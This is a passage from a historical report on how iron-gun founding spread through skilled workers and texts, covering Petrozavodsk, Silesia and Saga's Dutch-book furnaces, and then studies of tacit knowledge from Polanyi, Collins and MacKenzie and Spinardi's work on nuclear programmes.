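The two sets of figures also measure slightly different things. The earlier one counts guns sent to proof, and the later one counts guns bored, with Baird leaving out any castings that the founders had scrapped before they reached his mill. Half a year is also a short time to judge a foundry by. In the 1790s a firm that probably acted for John Wilkinson's works at Bradley had so many guns fail the British proof that it gave up the business.

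In 1789, the year of Baird's best results, Gascoigne designed a device called the "secret machine" for repairing cavities in the bore of a gun. According to Оболонская, the workmen found the cavity with a probe and took an impression of it with wax pushed up the bore on a pole. If the cavity was too big, they melted the gun down. Otherwise they drilled out the cavity, cut a thread in it, screwed in a plug, snapped off the stem and filed the plug flat. The machine had its own room, and the two men who worked it had taken an oath of secrecy.

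Plugging defects was official practice at Petrozavodsk, although it was fraud in Britain, where the Board's inspector had found screws in one of Tanner's guns. Оболонская credits the practice with cutting rejections so far that in 1799 only one gun out of 467 failed proof. Baird did not mention the machine to Rennie. Plugs may therefore partly explain his claim that none of the 260 guns had a serious defect in the bore, although the guns still had to survive the firing.

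Figures covering longer periods are less favourable. Two Soviet historians put the share of rejected guns under Gascoigne at 4 per cent, but a third, Balagurov, put the average at 15 per cent, and more recent historians follow him. The first official description of the works, published in 1803 when Gascoigne was at the height of his fame, gave no reject figures for his guns and didn't mention Yartsov. Still, the Board rejected about 15 per cent of the guns from Anthony Bacon and John Cookson, two of its regular suppliers. Even on the worst estimate, a works that could hardly make a sound gun in 1786 became a respectable foundry within a few years.

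### What the plans had achieved by August 1786

Russia had received Carron's patterns, plans and instructions before Gascoigne sailed. When he reached Petrozavodsk, the works there was still sending about one gun a week for proof testing, so the plans appeared to have achieved nothing.

That is probably too harsh. The papers may have been in Russia for only a few months, and there is no record of whether they had reached Petrozavodsk or whether anyone there had tried to follow them. Greig was trying to hire the man who had sent them, so it would have made sense to wait. The staff also lacked Carron's machines, and instructions for boring guns in the Carron manner were not much use without them. So the case shows that a nearly complete design had no visible effect in the short time Russia had it without the man who had sent it. Nobody tested whether Yartsov's men could have made it work given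 five years, money and machinery.

The men's contribution is harder to separate from the machinery's, because both came on the same ship. The order of events helps a little. Gascoigne first rebuilt one blast furnace to the proportions the English used for charcoal and replaced its wooden bellows with Smeaton's blowing cylinders. He cast his first gun before the end of 1786. Catherine was so pleased that she gave the mining school in St Petersburg shavings from its bore in a mahogany case.

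James Baird's mill did not bore its first gun until February 1788. The Scots must therefore have bored the first gun they made, and any others they finished in the next year or so, on the old Russian machines or on temporary equipment. If most of those guns passed proof, the furnaces and the men in charge of them made the difference, whereas if most failed, the boring mill deserves more of the credit. Baird gave no figures for those months.

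His account of the mill shows what his presence added. Carron had sent a cast-iron axle and some of the gear wheels, and the rest came from the Petrozavodsk furnaces. After four months he could bore a 30-pounder about as well as people usually did in Britain, where, as he remembered it, Carron considered it normal to spoil one gun in ten. He was not satisfied and kept altering the carriages, boring bars and cutters, making changes that went beyond anything in the plans. He also told Rennie that he rather regretted building the water wheel only 18 feet across.

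The Aleksandrovsk works was now making good guns, but it could still make bad engine parts, and it needed someone on the spot who knew how to keep them working. It was already making parts for a gold mine's steam engine when George Sherriff arrived in the autumn of 1789. Sherriff was a young Carron man who had spent two years with Boulton and Watt in Birmingham, and he had come hoping for a job, without waiting for an answer to his letter. He saw the parts finished and put the engine together at the mine. It started on 19 July 1791 and broke down the next day because some of the castings were faulty. Sherriff kept it going, on and off, until the end of 1792.

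### Charcoal, coal and the next improvement

Carron was famous for smelting with coke, but the Scots used charcoal in Russia. Baird told Rennie that he could "well imagine we use nothing but charcoal" in the blast furnaces. *In search of Samuel Penn, ironworker* (Hill, 2017) explains that Russian ironmasters generally felt no need to change because they had enormous forests and charcoal kept sulphur and silicon out of the iron. De Wendel had told the French navy that it needed coke to make guns like the British, but the Petrozavodsk works managed without it.

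The air furnaces, however, burned coal, which Оболонская calls the first use of coal in Russian metallurgy. The works had eleven of them by 1800 and used them to cast large guns and to remelt rejected ones with some good iron added. Remelting must have been useful there, since according to Baird the storehouse held hardly anything but bad guns. It may also be how the Scots coped with an ore that none of them had used before, because it allowed them to mix irons. But the method depended on British supplies. When Russia broke off relations with Britain in 1807, a year after Gascoigne's death, Armstrong, who had just taken over, had to find substitutes for the imports.

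A later case suggests that a change of fuel could cause problems even for an expert. In 1831 the Russian government hired Samuel Penn, an English ironworker, to introduce puddling, which turns brittle pig iron into bar iron in a reverberatory furnace. Penn ended up at a works in the Urals, where the local coal was unsuitable, so he burned firewood. His bar iron was better than that of English furnaces, but he used too much pig iron to make it. Hill thinks this may have been because Penn was used to coal. In 1839 the works recruited another Briton, Bernard Allender, who had puddled with wood in Sweden. Allender altered the furnaces and had the wood cut smaller, and by 1843 puddling was slightly cheaper than the best of the old methods. Gascoigne's men had avoided most of the difficulty of changing fuel by bringing their own coal.

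The Scottish methods spread well beyond Petrozavodsk. *Charles Gascoigne and his activities in Karelia and the Donbass* (Tarakanova, 2020) describes the Petrozavodsk works as a source of new technology for all of Russia, and Гольденберг quotes Tarakanova's view that working there for a time was almost compulsory for a Russian mechanic. Gascoigne also set up foundries at Kronstadt and at Lugansk in the south. Charles Baird started his own business in St Petersburg in 1792, building steam engines and later steamships with a workforce of serfs, some of them extremely skilled. So Russians did learn the work, at least well enough to carry it on. The Aleksandrovsk works cast some 40,000 guns over about a century.

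Russia acquired the British foundry technology of about 1790 but made little improvement to it over the next sixty years. In 1855 the boring shop was still using 14 machines that Gascoigne had installed in 1796. Pashkov found that the works had no more power in the late 1850s than at the end of the eighteenth century. Neglect and lack of money probably had as much to do with this as lack of skill, and Soviet historians blamed serfdom.

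Some of the guns from those years later came to Britain. British and French troops captured about 4,000 guns when they took Sevastopol in 1855. In the arsenal, a British officer named Hamley saw rows of unused guns, cast "as our own used to be in the Carron Foundry". Britain gave some of its share to Canadian cities as trophies. These trophies came from the Aleksandrovsk works, and one in Quebec, cast in 1799, has Gascoigne's name on it.

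For the next big change Russia went abroad again, but this time it sent its own experts. The American officer Thomas Rodman had developed a way to cast very large iron guns around a hollow core with cold water running through it, so that the metal cooled from the inside out. In the early 1860s two Russian artillery scientists, Gadolin and Pestich, went to the United States to study the method, and the Aleksandrovsk works was using it by 1865. Оболонская mentions no American founders coming with it. Unlike Yartsov, Gadolin and Pestich knew what to look for and could bring the method back to a foundry with nearly eighty years of unbroken practice in casting heavy iron guns.

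### Tula gunsmiths and a Scot in Silesia

Russia had tried sending its own people abroad before. By the usual account, two gunsmiths from Tula, Surnin and Leontiev, went to London in 1785 to learn how the English made muskets. The story is hard to confirm, and it omits the most important detail for this report, what they could make after their training. *France, Russia and Early Interchangeability in Firearms* (2019) argues that the Russians were telling the truth when they claimed in the early nineteenth century to have made musket locks with interchangeable parts. If they got the idea from abroad, it may well have come from France rather than from the London trip, because the French gunmaker Honoré Blanc had already claimed the same achievement.

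Prussia's attempt is better documented. In 1789 Count Reden toured British ironworks for the Prussian government with Johann Friedrich Wedding, its inspector of industrial buildings. They mainly wanted to learn how to design and run large coke furnaces, and they took notes on the plant and working methods they saw. Bailey says they concluded, as Carron's founders had thirty years earlier, that the industry depended on certain skilled tradesmen. Smeaton recommended John Baildon, the 16-year-old son of an engineer at Carron. Baildon had grown up around the furnaces and had studied mechanics, hydraulics and technical drawing.

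Reden made Baildon an offer in 1792 and advised him to collect any drawings and plans that might help in building a foundry. Baildon reached Silesia, a Prussian province with plenty of coal, the next year. In 1794 he began designing the furnaces for a new royal foundry at Gliwice, and he also supervised the construction. The coke furnace there made 2.5 tons of iron a day, about 50% more than John Fuller's furnace in Sussex had made in its best weeks. Baildon later helped design a larger works at Chorzów, which began production in 1802.

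Le Creusot had poured coke iron more than eight years before Baildon started on his designs, so the Gliwice furnace can't have been the first on the European continent to use coke, although Bailey calls it that. It may have been the first in the German lands. Baildon's furnaces seem to have had a smoother start than Le Creusot's, but Bailey is writing about the successes of Carron men and may have left out the setbacks.

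Prussia managed with one young man, whereas Gascoigne had wanted a dozen and then asked for more. This was partly because Baildon's task was easier. He had to build furnaces that made iron, not cast guns that would pass proof tests, and Silesia already had a state foundry, founded in 1754, where he could work while he drew up his plans. He could also both draw a furnace and run one, which was unusual. Reden had seen the British furnaces with an expert beside him and could have tried to build one from his notes. He hired Baildon anyway, perhaps because he doubted that the notes were enough, or perhaps because one salary was small compared with the cost of a furnace that didn't work.

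## Japanese domains that built gun furnaces from a Dutch book

In the 1850s several Japanese domains, territories whose lords governed under the shogun, Japan's military ruler, tried to make iron guns without a foreign founder to show them how. The shogunate kept out almost all Europeans except a few Dutch traders at Nagasaki, so the domains could not hire a foreign founder like Wilkinson or Gascoigne, but they could get a Dutch book. Of the gun cases, this one comes closest to testing how useful a design is without the people who had used it. The test is imperfect because the domains had good craftsmen of their own, and Saga, the most successful domain, eventually asked the Dutch questions.

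Saga, on the southern island of Kyushu, shared the duty of guarding Nagasaki harbour. According to Saga Museum's *Guarding Nagasaki Harbor and the Sign of Saga Domain's Modernization*, the domain was alarmed by a British frigate that entered the harbour in 1808 disguised as a Dutch merchant ship, and by Britain's defeat of China in the Opium War. Around 1850 Saga decided to build new batteries on islands outside the harbour and needed more guns than it could make in bronze. Iron was also cheaper than copper, although the Saga City Board of Education (2010), in *幕末佐賀藩の鋳鉄関連施設*, notes that nobody knows whether Saga's iron guns cost less in the end. Japanese founders could cast large bronze guns, but their furnaces could not melt enough iron at once for a large iron one.

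### Huguenin's book

The book was *Het gietwezen in 's Rijks ijzer-geschutgieterij te Luik* (1826), Major-General Ulrich Huguenin's account of casting at the iron-gun foundry he ran for the Dutch state in Liège, which then belonged to the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Two centuries earlier, Curtius had left Liège for Spain and de Geer had left it for Sweden, and both took workers with them or sent for them. Huguenin's book instead made the foundry's method available outside the city in print.

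*Origin and development of iron and steel technology in Japan* (Iida, 1980) describes the book as both a metallurgy textbook and a military manual, meant to help the Dutch catch up with Britain and France. Huguenin explained the properties of iron, how blast furnaces work, and how to cast shells and guns. He also covered the clay and sand for moulds and the firebricks that line a furnace and must not melt in its heat. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists a set of his plates, issued in Japan in 1856 on 14 large sheets.

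The domains obtained the book without theft. The Dutch traded at Nagasaki with the shogunate's permission, and Kaji's *高島流砲術の形成過程における長崎オランダ商館の役割と貢献* examines how their trading post supplied Japanese gunners with equipment and books. Huguenin's methods were not secret in Europe either, since a Paris publisher had brought out a 290-page French translation with plates, *Description de la fabrication des bouches à feu en fonte de fer* (1839).

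Several groups in Japan translated the book. In Edo, Itō Genboku, a physician who taught Dutch, worked on a translation with Sugitani Yōsuke, a pupil from Saga. In 1850 Saga made Sugitani the technical head of its new gun foundry, under an official named Motojima Tōdayū. Sugitani knew the text about as well as anyone in Japan, but neither he nor anyone he could ask had ever worked in a foundry of this kind.

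### Saga's first two years

The foundry stood at Tsuiji, just outside Saga castle. Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tsuiji reverberatory furnace* mentions that the domain recruited skilled men, including swordsmiths and metal casters, without regard to their social rank. Iida adds mathematicians to the list. They began the first reverberatory furnace in July 1850 and finished it in November. (The months at Saga are those of the old Japanese calendar, which ran a month or so behind the Western one.)

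Sugitani's 1852 memoir describes each of the first sixteen castings, and the Board of Education has published a summary. These were the main stages.

| Casting | Date | Iron loaded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 1850 | 900 kg | About 30 kg ran out of the furnace |
| 2 | February 1851 | 1,200 kg | Half stayed in the furnace; no gun |
| 5 | April 1851 | 900 kg | First gun, cast hollow; half the iron ran out |
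| 7 | May 1851 | 1,800 kg | All the iron melted |
| 8 | July 1851 | 1,800 kg | First gun cast solid |
| 14 | May 1852 | 1,800 kg | Iron flowed as well as Sugitani wanted |
| 15 | June 1852 | 7,200 kg in four furnaces | First 36-pounder |

The book helped Sugitani understand the early failures. Huguenin had warned that iron in too cool a furnace would change its nature and become like syrup, and this is what happened. The men knew the cause but did not immediately know how to cure it, and the sixth casting was the first without syrupy iron. An ironworker from Iwami, the province that supplied the metal, told them he had been through many such failures himself.

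Japanese materials also caused difficulties. Most of the iron on sale was rusty, and rusty pieces melted slowly. At the eighth casting the men tried stirring them into the already liquid iron. Everything melted, but it took a long time because they had not done this before, and the gun was worse than some of the earlier ones.

Boring the guns was no easier. Saga built its boring machine from drawings in Dutch documents, according to Saga Museum's *Model of boring machine of cannons*, and drove it with a water wheel. The wheel was not ready when the eighth gun needed boring, so the men turned the machine by hand. The bore came out crooked, and the gun burst when fired with a small charge. Once the wheel was ready, it often broke down. At first the cutter advanced only about 30 centimetres in a day and a night, and then boring stopped for months because the river fell.

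The summary of the memoir is probably wrong that eleven guns burst in tests. Sugitani describes tests of only five guns and says that six others were still untested, so eleven is more likely the number he had cast.

The tests were also harsher than ordinary proof tests. The gun from the twelfth casting burst when fired with 4.13 kilograms of powder and a 4.05-kilogram ball. At Woolwich, the proof charge for a 24-pounder was three-quarters the weight of the shot. The comparison is rough because small guns usually had proportionally heavier proof charges, but Saga's men seem to have kept adding powder until the barrel burst. They then examined the broken metal, and Sugitani recorded that in most cases it was slightly more even than the time before.

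The date of Saga's first success depends on what counts as success. The fifth casting produced a gun in April 1851, but Saga City's short biography of Motojima dates the first success to that October. Motojima wrote that everyone first felt relieved in June 1852, when the lord of Saga came to watch the fifteenth casting and the iron flowed well. That was almost two years after work began on the first furnace. That same month, the domain decided to cast its planned 80- and 150-pounders in bronze because it needed them quickly.

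### What the potters knew

Huguenin instructed readers to bake firebricks in a reverberatory furnace, but Saga needed firebricks to build its first one. Tokunaga (2026), in *佐賀藩の近代化事業と陶磁器*, shows from local diaries and foundry records that Saga's foundry took clay from two porcelain districts, Shiraishi and Shida, and fired its bricks there. Saga was one of Japan's main porcelain regions, and its potters already built kilns from large heat-resistant blocks and fired them at 1,250 to 1,300 °C.

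The go-between was a foot soldier named Nakamura, who also kept a sake shop. He had worked for the office that administered the porcelain districts and knew the people there, though he was not an engineer. In January 1852 he went to Shida with one of the swordsmiths to choose the earth for a batch of bricks. The first material used for the moulds, a clay from the Amakusa islands, had been poor, but the sand that potters scattered in their kilns to stop pots sticking worked well.

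Saga's potters would have needed time to adapt, because a furnace for melting iron is hotter than a porcelain kiln. A visitor from the Mito domain reported in 1855 that the finished furnaces kept leaning over and that Saga had rebuilt them 21 times.

Still, the book would have been much harder to use in a place without such craftsmen. Foreign craftsmen had brought their craft to the region. As Inoue and Ōhashi recount in the same journal, Japanese forces brought many Korean potters back from their invasions of the 1590s, and some of these potters started the region's porcelain industry.

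### An order for 200 guns

In July 1853, soon after an American squadron arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, the shogun's chief minister, Abe Masahiro, sent for an official from the Saga domain. The Japan Times (2018) reports that he asked whether Saga could make about 200 iron guns. Saga agreed to make 50. The Board of Education thinks the domain still doubted that it could cast them reliably.

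Saga built a second foundry at Tafuse to fill the order, and Saga Museum's *Picture of the Tafuse Cannon Casting Facility for the Shogunate Government* records that it cast all 50 guns. The guns took a long time to reach Edo, and in the autumn of 1859 the domain was still arranging to ship 32 guns that the shogunate had ordered.

During this work Saga got its first direct help from foreigners. In the summer of 1854 Motojima and Sugitani were allowed into the Dutch trading post. They took pieces of iron and broken castings and asked whether the metal was suitable for guns. A few days later they asked how much powder to use in test firings, and the next year Motojima questioned a Dutch captain about casting. The help was limited to conversation, and no founder worked beside them. Saga had made its first iron 36-pounders two years before the 1854 visit, but the guns it made afterwards were not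 based on the book alone.

### Hagi

The Chōshū domain, at the western end of Japan's main island, began later and had less to work from. According to MLIT's *Hagi Reverberatory Furnace*, a leaflet from Japan's tourism ministry, the domain sent four men to Saga in 1855, but Saga refused to share its methods. One of the four came back with rough sketches of the furnace but no detailed instructions for building or running it. Chōshū finished a furnace at Hagi, its capital, in 1856, but it failed and the domain soon gave up.

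Saga and Hagi seem at first to make an almost ideal comparison. Saga started with a complete translation, and its technical head had spent years on the text. It failed four times before it cast a gun, then kept going for another year until it was satisfied. Hagi started with a sketch, its men had made only a short and unwelcome visit, and it stopped within months.

MLIT's leaflet adds that Saga had the advantage of coal from its own mines and good iron ballast that its men secretly scavenged from foreign ships, while Hagi had to rely on charcoal and pig iron. Sugitani's memoir contradicts this, at least for the years when Saga learned to cast guns. His furnaces burned charcoal, about three tonnes each time, and melted pig iron from Iwami. Saga tried coal in 1854, with disappointing results. It may have used ballast at some point, but it made its first good guns without coal or ballast. Chōshū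 shared a border with Iwami, so it could probably have bought the same iron. The leaflet also wrongly says that the furnaces were for making wrought iron. They were for melting iron to cast.

Hagi may have had more information than the leaflet suggests, since Iida lists it among the places that used translations of Huguenin. The more serious problem with the comparison is that Chōshū may never have built a full-sized furnace. The Yamaguchi Prefectural Archives hold a domain record of November 1856 that calls the furnace a *hinagata*, or trial model, and they explain that Chōshū dropped its plans for a proper one because it lacked the money. Saga had four furnaces, a duty to defend Nagasaki, and later a large order from the shogunate. It would have looked much like Hagi if it had stopped after its first few castings. The case therefore can't show how much the missing instructions mattered,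 though it does show that a sketch was not enough to save Chōshū from a period of trial and error that it could not afford.

Other domains did better. Satsuma, at the southern tip of Kyushu, built its furnace after Saga's, and Iida calls the result a brilliant success but gives no test figures. Satsuma's lord encouraged his engineers by reminding them that the people of Saga and the West were human like them.

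### Nirayama and its visitors from Saga

Saga was secretive with some outsiders, but in 1853 it let Hatta Hyōsuke study its furnace on behalf of Egawa Tan'an. Egawa was an official planning a furnace for the shogunate in Izu, south-west of Edo. His project, which ended up at Nirayama, had its own office for translating Dutch books, so it had both the Dutch text and Hatta's report on a foundry he had seen working.

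The shogunate still had to ask Saga repeatedly for experienced men, and in 1857 Sugitani went to Nirayama with another engineer and a team of craftsmen to rebuild the furnace. Izu also had no porcelain districts to turn to. Tokunaga found that labourers who specialised in earthworks first tried to make the firebricks, but they made little progress and the job passed to tilemakers.

*Takeaways from the World Heritage Listing* says that Nirayama made serviceable big guns. Metallurgists who later ran melting experiments to see what the furnace could have done concluded that it had made at least three iron guns, but that the casting had not gone well because the founders could not get pig iron with enough silicon. Some silicon helps the carbon in iron separate out as graphite, and with too little the iron tends to set white and hard. The 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica had said that silicon made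 iron brittle, as too much of it can.

The metallurgists also estimated that a melt at Nirayama took about eight hours from lighting the furnace to the end of the pour. Sugitani wrote that the work at Saga took 80 to 100 hours. His figure may include drying and warming the furnace, but if the iron was hot for much of that time, it would have lost carbon and turned into hard white iron. European founders knew of this danger. Sugitani noted that some of his guns were rather hard, but in the summary of his memoir he doesn't connect this with the length of the melt.

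### Ōshima's blast furnace

Ōshima Takatō thought the iron itself was the main obstacle. Ōshima, a physician's son from the Nambu domain in the north-east, had studied Dutch and gunnery at Nagasaki and had translated Huguenin with a fellow student. In the mid-1850s he was one of three engineers from other domains who built a reverberatory furnace for Mito, north-east of Edo.

Most Japanese iron came from iron sand, which workers smelted with charcoal in a low clay furnace called a *tatara*. Ōshima told a Mito official in 1854 that this iron would never be suitable for guns, because it did not flow well or come out uniform, and no *tatara* could supply enough of it. He compared it to ordinary rice, which nobody can knead into a smooth paste however well it is polished, and compared iron smelted from ore to the sticky rice used for cakes. He said he would never agree to make a cannon from iron-sand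 iron, but Mito cast a mortar from it in 1856.

Ōshima built a Western blast furnace at Kamaishi, in his home domain, where there was good ore. He had Huguenin's chapter on blast furnaces, and the region's people had been smelting ore as well as iron sand for generations. The furnace burned charcoal and had water-driven bellows. It made its first iron in December 1857, or January 1858 by the Western calendar, but did not run smoothly until 1859. In the meantime Ōshima and his colleagues changed the bellows and the opening for loading the furnace, began roasting the ore, and stopped adding limestone.

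Two other blast furnaces did worse. Satsuma had built one in 1854 but could not get enough raw material or find enough buyers. The Hakodate governor's administration built another in the far north, but it failed when run on iron sand. All three projects drew on Huguenin's book, which suggests that ore and local experience explain much of the difference in results.

Kamaishi's iron came too late to help Mito, whose gun project collapsed in 1858, partly because of its lord's political troubles. Most of the iron went into coins, farm tools and household goods. By 1868 the district had about ten furnaces and was making about 3,000 tonnes a year.

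Foreign equipment and engineers did not guarantee success at Kamaishi either. In the 1870s the new national government rejected Ōshima's plan for five small furnaces and chose a German engineer's plan for two large ones with a steam railway. The works opened in 1880 with British furnaces and a British engineer, and closed in 1882 after repeated failures. Its private successor went back to small furnaces like Ōshima's before trying the large ones again. Iida tells this story partly to criticise officials who deferred to foreigners, but the failure resembles that of Richters at La Cavada. He too knew his method better than the local materials.

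### How good Saga's guns were

Sugitani thought the gun from the fourteenth casting was still inferior to a Western one, but not by much. He was judging his own work, and he had not yet fired the gun. But in April 1857 two of Saga's 36-pounders burst at Shinagawa, in the batteries that guarded Edo. Saga investigated and told the shogunate that the Iwami iron was probably to blame. It also reduced the powder charges for its guns at Nagasaki, so it evidently thought other guns might have the same fault.

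In 1858 Dutch visitors to the Nagasaki batteries asked who had made the iron guns and why they were so thick. They were told that the guns came from Saga, which had not yet perfected its casting and had added metal as a precaution. John Browne and de Bande's founders had shown their skill by making iron guns lighter without weakening them. Saga could make guns good enough for a battery, but only by making them heavier.

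This was still a considerable achievement for men working from a text and a few drawings. They needed four months to build a furnace, nine to cast a gun and nearly two years to cast one that satisfied them. Indret, with William Wilkinson on site, had taken about twenty months to begin regular work. Saga's men had help from bronze founders, swordsmiths and potters, and their lord kept paying while guns burst. After seven years they still had not solved the problem of the iron.

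By then the design was also old. Saga City says that these were muzzle-loading guns of the 1820s that fired round shot, and that enthusiasm for the furnaces faded once the shogunate allowed the domains to buy foreign weapons in 1859. Saga later bought breech-loading Armstrong guns from Britain and used them in the civil war of 1868.

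## What designs achieved with and without skilled workers

Of the foundries described so far, only Saga's made heavy iron guns from a foreign design without first hiring someone who had used it. The table below compares it with the others, counting time from when the experts arrived or building began. A "good" gun here means one that satisfied the people running the foundry, because proof results survive for only some foundries.

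| Works | What it acquired | Who came with it | Time to first good gun | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buxted, 1540s | A way to mould iron guns in one piece | Probably Peter Baude, a bronze founder | Under a year | The Weald made guns for two more centuries |
| Liérganes, 1617 | Blast furnaces | Walloon founders, who were slow to arrive | About 18 years | 26,000 serviceable guns by 1826, with La Cavada |
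| Finspång, from 1627 | Walloon furnaces and forges | A large group of Walloon ironworkers | Unknown | Sweden took over England's export trade |
| Tula, 1632 | A water-powered ironworks | Gunsmiths from the Low Countries and Sweden | Unknown | Russia still had to buy weapons abroad in 1653 |
| Carron, 1759 | English coke furnaces and boring machines | English furnacemen and a cylinder borer | Uncertain; many early guns burst | Carron supplied Britain, Spain and Russia |
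| La Cavada, 1763 | Solid casting | Richters and some French founders | A few fair years, then many failures | The navy went back to hollow casting in 1781 |
| Indret, 1777 | Solid casting with air furnaces | William Wilkinson | About 20 months to regular work | Indret stopped making guns in 1827 |
| Petrozavodsk, 1786 | Patterns, plans, instructions and machines | Gascoigne and 12 craftsmen, then others | Months to the first gun, about 3 years to consistent results | Some 40,000 guns in about a century |
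| Saga, 1850 | A Dutch book | Nobody | 9 months to the first gun, nearly 2 years to a satisfactory one | At least 50 guns, then imported weapons |
| Hagi, 1855 | A sketch, and perhaps the same book | Nobody | Never | Chōshū gave up after a trial furnace |

Foundries with experts were not clearly faster than those without. Saga, which had none, took about as long as Indret and far less time than Liérganes, which both did. The advantage of having experts is clearer in the long-term results. The works that made guns for generations all had experienced outsiders at or near the start, whereas Saga never quite perfected its guns.

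### Harris on coal and workmen

John Harris, a historian of French attempts to acquire British technology, gave an influential explanation of why experts mattered. His *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century* attributed Britain's industrial lead largely to new methods that burned coal.

Coal is dirtier than charcoal and varies more from one source to another. A trade that switched to coal had to learn which coals to use, how to stoke the fire, and how to protect the glass or metal from the fumes. In Harris's account, workmen held most of this knowledge and passed it on at the furnace, and their employers often could not explain it. A French inspector could draw a British furnace accurately and still not know how to run it. Reports alone were therefore seldom enough, and the French government went to great trouble to recruit workers. The Society for the History of Technology's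 *John R. Harris* calls the thesis "unsettling", since it credits much of a nation's industrial genius to people near the bottom of the hierarchy.

*Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* (Harris, 1998) uses many unpublished papers to examine how France obtained British workers and machines, how Britain applied its laws, and whether French espionage had much success. Case studies like these can show where a particular attempt stalled, but they can't measure how much of the difficulty came from a lack of skill.

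The gun cases mostly support his argument. France took sixteen years to get from Jars's trial of coke smelting to Le Creusot's first coke iron, and the works still had trouble afterwards. The argument probably doesn't depend on coal, though, since La Cavada burned charcoal and relied just as heavily on its loaders. Any large furnace seems to have needed this kind of judgement while nobody fully understood its chemistry.

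Hiring a skilled worker did not always transfer the skill, either. *On Early Technology Transfer*, an essay from the European industrial heritage network ERIH, notes that migrants often had trouble repeating familiar processes with different raw materials and tools. Richters is one example.

Historians also disagree about how much British skill explains. In *Britain's Atlantic slave economy, the market for knowledge and skills*, Zahedieh accepts that English metalworkers had an international reputation by 1700, but warns that the evidence is anecdotal and that nobody can test it rigorously. Berg and Hudson argue that apprenticeship was patchy in the regions that industrialised, and that craftsmen's skills grew in response to demand from the colonies, especially the slave plantations. If they are right, craftsmen gained their skill partly by filling orders, which fits the Brownes' claim that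 nobody could cast large guns without first casting many small ones for merchants.

### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's laser

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, coined the term "tacit knowledge". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip steers into the fall. For a given lean, the curvature of the path he needs is inversely proportional to the square of his speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi also described a machine imported into Hungary for blowing light bulbs. It failed for a year to make one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

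The sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge moves between laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) follows the spread of a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The hard part of building one was passing an even electrical discharge through gas at atmospheric pressure without causing an arc. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at five in North America.

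Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people who had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run and gave up. Collins later gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* of what a copyist could miss. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but the wire to the electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

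Anyone could write down some of this knowledge, such as the length of a wire, once they realised that it mattered. Some scientists also withheld information, answering visitors' questions but volunteering nothing. One told Collins that a published article never contains enough for others to repeat the work.

Written instructions could even make the job look harder than it was. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and could not make them. Another succeeded completely with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, as did an American laboratory that used pieces of aluminium banister rail.

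Collins allowed that a laboratory working from publications might build the laser by reinventing it. A British and a French laboratory had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in developing the more advanced version. By 1974 a much fuller article was available, with scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory that used it began by phoning its authors.

Collins later reported a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), about a Russian measurement of how little energy a sapphire crystal loses when it vibrates. Other scientists needed years of effort to repeat it, and personal contact and trust were important. But Collins suggested that a small addition to published reports would help, so he evidently thought scientists could write down some of the missing knowledge.

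Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, finds a tension in Collins's work. Collins treats tacit knowledge as something real that people either have or lack, but elsewhere he argues that scientists may be unable to tell whether someone has done an experiment properly until they agree on what the result should be. That would make it hard to say who has the skill. The problem is less serious for lasers and guns, because people can see whether a laser runs or whether a gun bursts in proof firing.

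### Nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to a much larger project. They drew on the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, and accounts of how nuclear weapons spread. Their definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes anything that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both William Wilkinson's experience and any secrets he had chosen not to write down.

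In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that many of them were doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

Later national programmes are a closer parallel to the gun foundries. The dates below come from the reprint of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

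| Country | Start of development to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A stolen diagram and description |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1952 | People who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955–1960 | No sign that it copied a weapon |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible design notes |

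Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, gave the Soviets a description of the American atomic bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it because that seemed safest, but they still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. They took slightly longer than the Americans had.

Britain also set out to copy the American bomb. It had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, and they knew the design well. But they had not taken part in every stage of making the bomb, and none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

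Even with these people, Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union. Stalin had given his project enormous priority, while Britain had fewer resources for making nuclear material and had trouble getting skilled staff released from other work, so the extra year doesn't mean these people were no use. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other things a state needs, including nuclear material, computing power, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a large project. A shortage of any of these can delay a programme in ways that look like a lack of skill.

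The first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against the idea that bomb-making knowledge is purely local. Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how hard it would be, and they could draw on skills from civil nuclear power and other weapons work. But American officials said that Pakistan took several years to master a tested design that China had given it. One of them reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Saga had similar trouble with its first castings.

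### Why copying may have become harder

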